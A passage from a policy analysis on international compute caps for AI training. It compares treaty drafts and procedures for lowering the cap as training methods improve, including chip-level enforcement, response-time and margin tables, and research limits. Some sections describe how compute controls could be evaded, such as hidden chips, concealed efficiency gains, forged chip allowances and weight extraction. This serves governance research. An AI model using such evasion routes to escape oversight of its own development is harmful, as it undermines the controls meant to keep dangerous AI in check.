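The web version has the opposite weakness, because a simple majority can raise the cap as easily as lower it. The council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt one kind of project from the cap, but only a simple majority to raise the cap for everyone. A better treaty would combine the two versions by letting a majority lower the cap but requiring consensus to raise it.

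### Stopping runs without changing the cap

Both versions also let the technical staff act quickly by pausing a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the staff consider it safe to continue. Pausing every run above 10^23 FLOP would have the same effect as a tenfold cut in the cap, but the pause would not expire after 30 days.

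Under the paper's rules, the United States or China could also block any new training run above 10^22 FLOP on its own, because inspectors from both countries have to approve it. The technical staff could bar a training method from runs of that size by removing it from the list of approved techniques.

These powers cover the two orders of magnitude just below the cap, a gap that methods improving 20× a year would close in about 18 months. They are less secure than a lower cap because either country could veto a pause or a change to the list, and a country whose runs were refused could refuse the other's in return. Such retaliation would keep training runs small, but it might also destroy the treaty. None of these powers applies to runs below 10^22 FLOP, which developers don't have to report.

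Monitoring would also help show when a cut was needed, because the technical staff can test any model from a reported run to decide whether the thresholds need to change. But neither version sets a testing interval, so the staff would have to choose one and justify it in the budget.

### Yearly conferences and automatic cuts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would initially ban training above 10^24 FLOP. For systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards. Miotti and Wasil expect dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so their draft requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. But it doesn't specify what majority could lower the cap or when a new cap would take effect. The parties would promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to adjust the thresholds, but until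 it exists, a few states could delay a cut indefinitely.

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, regardless of training compute. MIRI's draft likewise bans developing superintelligence by any method. Governments could use such a ban to stop a particular project while still debating the cap, if they recognised the danger before training finished.

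*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to review the cap, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute, the panel could adjust the cap. For example, if a score that once took 4 × 10^23 FLOP now took 10^23, the panel could divide the cap by four.

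This method would measure algorithmic progress directly, and the cap could fall without proof that a model was dangerous, which would avoid much of the scientific dispute that could slow a revision. However, developers would have a reason to hide their efficiency gains, since every gain they revealed would lower the cap for everyone. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of test, because the compute needed to reach different scores has fallen at very different rates. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave that choice open and want a substantial safety margin until tests improve.

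They cite the European Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold as an example of fast revision, but even the Commission must wait three to six months for objections. A panel that could set the cap on its own would be faster, but governments would have to trust it with a decision worth billions of dollars to their companies.

### Rules that expire on the chip

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, consider enforcing limits through the chips. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a small security processor that blocks forbidden uses, possibly including training runs above a FLOP limit. Governments would change the rules by signing a software update.

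Countries would still have to negotiate the thresholds that determine which chips need the device. Aarne and Petrie expect them to renegotiate those thresholds continuously, because no technical mechanism could force a country that makes its own chips to include the device. They also suggest that a small group of major states sign every update to the rules on the chips, and that each update expire after a set time, such as three months. A chip without a valid update would lock down.

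If the states couldn't agree on a new limit, training would stop instead of continuing under the old one. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others gave it what it wanted. They suggest letting a majority extend the current rules, but the majority could then keep extending an outdated cap. A treaty could reduce both problems by requiring each extension to lower the cap, for instance by half.

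Aarne and Petrie also question whether the world needs to hold AI below a fixed limit. They expect that developers with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. Under a universal cap, nobody could legally train those stronger models, so defenders would have to rely on stronger models that existed before the treaty.

The hardware for tamper-proof limits isn't ready, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to need several years of research. They think that within a year developers could produce simpler software that gives each chip a fixed allowance of computation and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. A regulator could then tighten the rules by refusing to renew the allowance, but skilled attackers might be able to forge a renewal.

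### Why clauses for loosening don't work in reverse

Finke's proposed agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing its compute limits. Those conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties can't agree on them by the end of the term, they can extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

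A party could also leave with four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a state outside the treaty that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and the treaty's members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. About three-quarters of a sample of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods. Miotti and Wasil require six months' notice, and MIRI requires twelve. MIRI also requires the departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

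Finke acknowledges that AI will keep improving under a fixed cap, but his recommendation includes no procedure for lowering it. If the cap stayed the same for the five years, methods would improve by 2.4 orders of magnitude at a rate of 3× a year, and by 6.5 at 20× a year.

Clauses for raising a cap and clauses for lowering one differ mainly in what happens when states disagree. The old cap stays in both cases, but failing to raise it delays the benefits of better AI, while failing to lower it lets the danger grow. Requiring consensus and strong evidence is therefore sensible before raising a cap but risky before lowering one. The organisation that Finke proposes can spend years working out when AI is safe enough, while a body that lowers the cap has to act on early and incomplete signs of danger.

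Finke's expiry date adds a further risk, because the cap would presumably disappear if the parties couldn't agree on either the conditions or an extension after five years. Aarne and Petrie describe another one-way design, in which chip rules can become more permissive but never stricter. This would reassure chip owners, but it would also rule out lowering the cap.

Notice periods for withdrawal also affect tightening the cap, because a state that loses a vote on a lower cap may decide to leave. If the lower cap took effect within a month, it would bind that state for another eleven months under MIRI's rule but only three under Finke's.

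### The shortest and longest paths to a lower cap

The table starts from the moment a warning reaches the people who can act on it.

| Proposal | Shortest lawful path | Longest lawful path |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, web version | Same day, with a council vote within 30 days | No limit, if the council rejects the cut or too few members attend |
| MIRI, paper | Same day, with American and Chinese approval within 30 days | No limit, if either country refuses |
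| Miotti and Wasil | As soon as the parties can meet and agree | No limit, with up to a year between meetings |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | About three months if the treaty copies the EU procedure | No limit, if objections succeed |
| Aarne and Petrie | Up to three months after all the major states sign, while old updates expire | No limit, if a majority keeps extending the old rules |
| Finke | No procedure for lowering the cap | No procedure for lowering the cap |

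As written, MIRI's web version is the best of these, because its shortest path takes a day and no single state can block it. The version in the paper reflects the distribution of power more realistically, but a refusal by the United States or China would bring the old cap back after a month. The old cap could then stay in place for years, which matters more than the month itself.

MIRI could fix most of this by changing one sentence so that an emergency cut stays in force until the council votes to lift it. Six absent members could then only prolong the lower cap. Under the paper's rules, the United States and China would both have to agree before the old cap returned. One risk is that a single official could halt a large part of the AI industry on weak evidence. In the web version, a majority of the council could reverse a false alarm within days, and two-thirds could dismiss a Director-General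 who abused the power. In the paper's version, either country could keep a mistaken cut in force against the other's wishes, so governments might still insist on a time limit.

A lower cap also has to be enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine which enforcement methods fail first as the compute limit falls. They expect inspectors to keep control of chips in monitored data centres and to track most new ones, because so few companies can make them. Finding chips that are already hidden is the first task to become unmanageable. Sales records and other sources link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company, leaving 4.5 million that are not linked to any.

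Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Even under MIRI's original cap, inspectors would therefore need informants and chip records to find hidden sites. Each time the cap was lowered, they would have to look for smaller sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

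## What margin follows if revision takes several years

Treaties, company rules and national laws differ most in how long it takes to decide on a change and bring it into force. The table lists shorter and longer delays for each step.

| Step | Shorter delays | Longer delays |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | 3 months under Anthropic's 2023 policy | Up to 6 months between Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 |
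| Testing | 4 days for GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 months to build the Zero Energy range before testing could begin |
| Scientific agreement | 2 months for the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in | 8.5 months for the second *International AI Safety Report*; almost 7.5 years for the climate panel's sixth assessment |
| Decision | 6 months for an unopposed change to the chemical weapons list | 21 months from the Salisbury attack to the Novichok decision; 7 years for the Kigali Amendment |
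| Entry into force | 2 months for US export thresholds after October 2000 | 6 months for the Novichok listing; 7–8 months for ozone adjustments; 16 months for shipping limits; 19–27 months for ozone amendments |
| Compliance | No extra time for the Novichok listing | 1 year for the North-East Atlantic limits; about 4 years before the first deep cut in CFCs |

The cases are good enough to estimate three plausible response times for a compute cap. Adding up a column would be misleading, though, because some steps overlap and some of the longest delays come from industries that had to replace equipment.

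### Three response times

All three start with the same testing routine, in which a dangerous ability can go unreported for up to four months. They also end with the same three months for compliance, mainly so inspectors can find smaller chip clusters. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to find and register their clusters when the treaty begins. Later searches should be a little faster, since inspectors will already know where most chips are.

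| Step | Delegated decision (months) | Contested no-objection procedure (months) | Ratified amendment (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a test and running it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scientific agreement | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Proposal and decision | A few days | 21 | 24 |
| Entry into force | Immediate | 6 | 27 |
| Compliance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 36 | 72 |

In the nine-month case, a standing scientific body confirms the finding and a technical body lowers the cap on its own authority. The three-year case uses the timeline of the Novichok listing, including the seven months before any state made a proposal. It slightly overstates the delay, because the OPCW spent about six weeks of that time confirming what the chemical was.

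The six-year case is the most optimistic of the three. It assumes that the finding comes just too late for that year's scientific report, that negotiation takes two years, and that the revision takes 27 months to enter into force, as the Kigali Amendment did. Kigali took far longer than two years to negotiate, and China joined well after it entered into force.

### How large the margins are

The next table shows how many times lower than the danger level the cap must be when the response time begins, with orders of magnitude in brackets.

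| Response time | Methods improve 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.3 (0.4) | 3.8 (0.6) | 9.5 (1.0) | 22 (1.3) |
| 3 years | 27 (1.4) | 216 (2.3) | 8,000 (3.9) | 216,000 (5.3) |
| 6 years | 729 (2.9) | 47,000 (4.7) | 64 million (7.8) | 47 billion (10.7) |

The required margin grows exponentially with the length of the process. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 20× a year, going from nine months to three years multiplies the required margin by about 850. At 60× a year, that compute halves every two months, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, so postponing a meeting by two months would double the required margin.

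None of these figures includes an allowance for uncertainty about the danger level. Suppose that allowance is one order of magnitude, methods improve 20× a year, and danger begins at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap could then be at most about 5 × 10^24 FLOP with the nine-month process, 6 × 10^21 with the three-year process, and 8 × 10^17 with the six-year process. A single H100 chip could reach that last cap in a quarter of an hour. No government could enforce a cap that low, so a treaty that relies on ratified amendments would fail at this rate of progress wherever the parties set the cap.

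Developers also have a reason to want a fast revision procedure, because a treaty that can be tightened within months can safely start with a much higher cap than one that takes years to change.

### What a cap of 10^24 FLOP would buy

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. To see how long it would last, suppose danger began at 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods available at the end of 2025. This is about the size of the largest training runs known at the time, and MIRI did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, so the true level may have been higher. It could also have been lower if developers had not yet made the best use of those methods.

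The cap is then 500 times below the danger level, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. The middle row below gives the time buffer in years, and the other rows give the buffer if the assumed danger level is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Danger level with the methods of 2025 | 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

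A nine-month response fits within all these buffers. A three-year response fits at all three danger levels if progress is 3× a year, at two of them if it is 6×, and at none if it is 20×. A six-year response fits only with the slowest progress and the highest danger level. So for this cap, the choice of procedure matters more than a tenfold error in the danger level.

The buffer has been shrinking since the end of 2025, whether or not a treaty exists. By December 2026, the buffers in the middle row are down to 4.7, 2.5 and 1.1 years. If the treaty took effect at the end of 2027, less than a month would be left at 20× a year.

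Suppose instead that the treaty had begun at the end of 2025, methods improved 6× a year, and the parties changed the cap only at a review every three years. By the first review, the margin would have fallen from 500× to 2.3×, which less than six months of further progress would use up. The review would have to cut the cap 216-fold, to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, just to restore the original margin. The second review would have to cut it to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

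Other proposals would leave less time. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which forbid training above a fixed amount of compute: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. If danger began at 5 × 10^26, a cap of 10^25 would have the same buffers as the top row of the table. A cap of 10^27 would have no buffer, because it would already permit a dangerous run.

### Cuts that don't wait for a new agreement

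A treaty could schedule cuts to the cap from the start, as the 1987 ozone treaty did with its second CFC cut. If the cap fell by 14% every month, it would shrink by a factor of six each year. If methods also improved 6× a year, the margin would stay the same, and the parties would need their slow procedure only to correct the schedule. If methods improved 20× a year instead, the margin would shrink by a factor of 3.3 each year, so a correction that took three years would need a margin of 37× rather than 8,000×.

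If the schedule overestimates how fast training methods improve, the cap will block training unnecessarily. With a forecast of 6× a year and actual improvement of 3×, the cap would be eight times lower than necessary after three years. The cuts would also continue whether or not AI was becoming more dangerous, and a cap starting at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in about two and a half years. States with large AI industries might refuse to commit to such large cuts in advance. Letting a supermajority pause the schedule when measured progress is slow would make it easier to accept, but would also give developers a reason to hide their progress.

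Letting a technical body lower the cap at once shortens the response from three years to nine months, but governments may distrust such a body. Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials could impose restrictions with little or no benefit, which is one reason they let each council member veto the body's decisions. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar problem with rules enforced on chips. If a majority can change the rules, it could throttle the type of chip or model that one rival state mainly uses, so major states will insist on a veto. With vetoes, however, the system tolerates as much risk as its most risk-tolerant member does.

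A cap on total FLOP is harder to abuse in this way. Governments would probably find it easier to delegate control of that one number than a general power to write rules for AI.

An automatic freeze would go further, stopping all new runs above a preset level, say 10^22 FLOP, from when the scientific body certified a warning until the parties agreed on a new cap. The original margin would then have to cover only the six months of detection, a factor of 2.4 at 6× a year or 4.5 at 20×. But the freeze level would also eventually become too high. Dropping from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP gains about 31 months at 6× a year, just over the 30 months that the rest of a contested procedure takes, but only 18 months at 20×.

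Each false alarm would halt legal training around the world, and Ho and colleagues' method for detecting faster progress raises too many of them to be the trigger on its own. A freeze could also reward cheating. Aarne and Petrie point out that if chips lock down when states fail to renew the rules, a state that has secretly evaded the controls can refuse to renew them and disable everyone else's chips. Such a state could prolong a training freeze for the same reason. Aarne and Petrie's partial remedy is to let chips that serve existing models keep running under restrictive basic rules, but they expect this to be technically very hard in early versions.

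The parties could also make the cap easier to lower than to raise, for example by requiring a majority to lower it and consensus to raise it. One state could then no longer hold up a cut. If a special session met within three months of a confirmed warning and developers had three more months to comply, the whole response would take a year, and the margin would be a factor of 6 or 20 at those rates. But mistaken cuts would be hard to undo. A country behind in AI could keep an unnecessary cut in place simply because it hurt the leaders more. Letting a majority reverse a cut soon after it is made would catch some of these mistakes, although a major power that expected to be outvoted might still stay out of the agreement.

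The opposite design, in which rules can only loosen, would not work even if the first limit were very strict, because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, better methods could eventually make runs below that limit dangerous.

The most promising approach is to lower the cap on a schedule that covers expected progress and have a technical body revise it for any progress beyond that. If the cap were scheduled to fall sixfold a year and a correction took nine months, the margin for delay would be a factor of 2.5 with methods improving 20× a year, and 5.6 with methods improving 60× a year. The allowance for uncertainty about the danger level would then be larger than the margin for delay.

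### Limits on research into better methods

Slower progress would reduce the margin needed more than any voting rule would. If research limits held improvement to 1.5× a year, a three-year response would require a margin of 3.4×, and a six-year response would require 11×. The 1.5× rate is an assumption, since nobody has tried such limits.

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This monitoring might be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

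They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the practical objections are serious. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that won't cooperate, and that states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes than military data centres. Rules aimed at people would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. This problem is pressing because Anthropic has already said AI is dramatically speeding up the company's work. If the limits failed unnoticed and methods improved 6× a year, a margin sized for 1.5× a year and a three-year response would run out in eight months.

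The cap might slow algorithmic research even without a ban on such research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop a range of innovations and notes that some require training large models. According to a literature review and small-scale tests described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest advances have historically taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tadepalli cites a breakdown of progress from 2012 to 2023 in which all but a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, came from changes that help more at larger scale.

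But a cap on each run does not limit the number of runs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and then start another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes in its model that total experimental compute drives progress. If so, a cap would hardly slow research unless states also limited the chips available for experiments. Much recent progress may also come from better data, including data written by larger models, and developers could keep using such data under a cap.

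### The costs of a very low cap

A large margin means a low cap, and MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Its draft allows exceptions for areas such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, so the loss would be better general-purpose systems that would have been safe but that nobody could legally train.

Repeated cuts would soon affect ordinary computing. MIRI estimated that a run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars. A 216-fold cut would bring that below $5,000 at the same prices. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. If that continued, a run at the new limit would cost about $1,400 after three years. After a second cut of the same size and another three years, a run at the limit would cost about two dollars, and one H100 could finish it in six hours.

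MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP, partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. A cap of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would remove that protection and be extremely difficult to verify. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily inspectors could find data centres with 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer graphics chips because states could hardly recall the ones already sold, but they note that the best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker for AI than the best data-centre chips.

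Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. With progress at 6× a year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP could therefore be cut perhaps once, by a factor of 216, before enforcement broke down. If research limits held progress to 1.5× a year, the same reduction would be spread over about 13 years.

### Models that a later cut cannot recall

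A lower cap would apply only to future training. Models trained legally under the old cap would remain, and the most worrying would be those trained in the last months before the cut, when training methods were best and the margin was smallest.

Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban possessing and using systems above its threshold as well as developing them, so if the parties lowered the threshold, existing models above the new one would become illegal. Proving that those models had been deleted would be difficult. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads many copies of a model's weights across different chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical signals, and the developer would be best placed to do it.

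Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard each is to reverse. He thinks states can recover from a refusal to accept inspections or from compromised monitoring equipment, but that algorithmic progress or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. The parties should therefore size the margin for a slow response and fast progress, even if they expect neither.

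### Sudden jumps in progress

All these calculations assume that methods improve at a steady rate, but a single discovery could use up a margin that looked sufficient on average. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute budgets of 2017, the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the design it replaced. That is 1.9 orders of magnitude, or almost two and a half years of progress at 6× a year. Adoption took time, so the margin would not have disappeared at once, but a nine-month margin at that rate, even with a tenfold allowance, would have been too small.

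There may also be much progress left to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured by the computation a brain performs by adulthood. If AI that improves its own methods closed that gap, a danger level of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall to 5 × 10^21. The comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop before a cap becomes unenforceable.

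The parties could add a larger allowance for jumps, which would lower the cap further. They could also require approval for new training methods, as MIRI's draft does for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so that inspectors see a major change before developers use it at full scale. Inspectors would still miss changes made in runs below that threshold or in hidden runs.

### Whether compute tracks danger well enough

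Some critics would reject the whole calculation because it assumes danger begins at a certain amount of compute. Models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability, even among leading developers. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by tuning it further or letting it work longer on each answer, and Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether thresholds should count the compute this uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better algorithms can also make qualitatively new abilities possible, which a single efficiency factor doesn't capture.

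*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a theoretical argument that a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have only a narrow advantage in predicting text over someone with a fixed budget of $1,000. Both benefit from better methods and chips, and extra compute brings diminishing returns. If the advantage in predicting text is a good measure of ability, even a very low cap would not keep its users far behind the frontier for long. But a small difference in prediction error could separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. The result also depends on methods and chips continuing to improve for everyone, which research limits are meant to prevent.

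MIRI concedes that compute tracks ability only roughly, but says it is the best quantity a regulator can measure before a system exists. Compute would also track ability more closely if limits on research kept methods from changing much. A cap only has to be low enough that even the most efficient developer can't build a dangerous system under it, so it doesn't need to rank models correctly. The margin can therefore account for the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured.

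A wider margin works well against errors whose size the parties can estimate. It would offer little protection against an entirely different kind of AI that needs far less compute, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not be robust to one. States would instead have to depend on tests of systems trained below the cap, intelligence about unusual research, and a ban on dangerous AI however developers build it.
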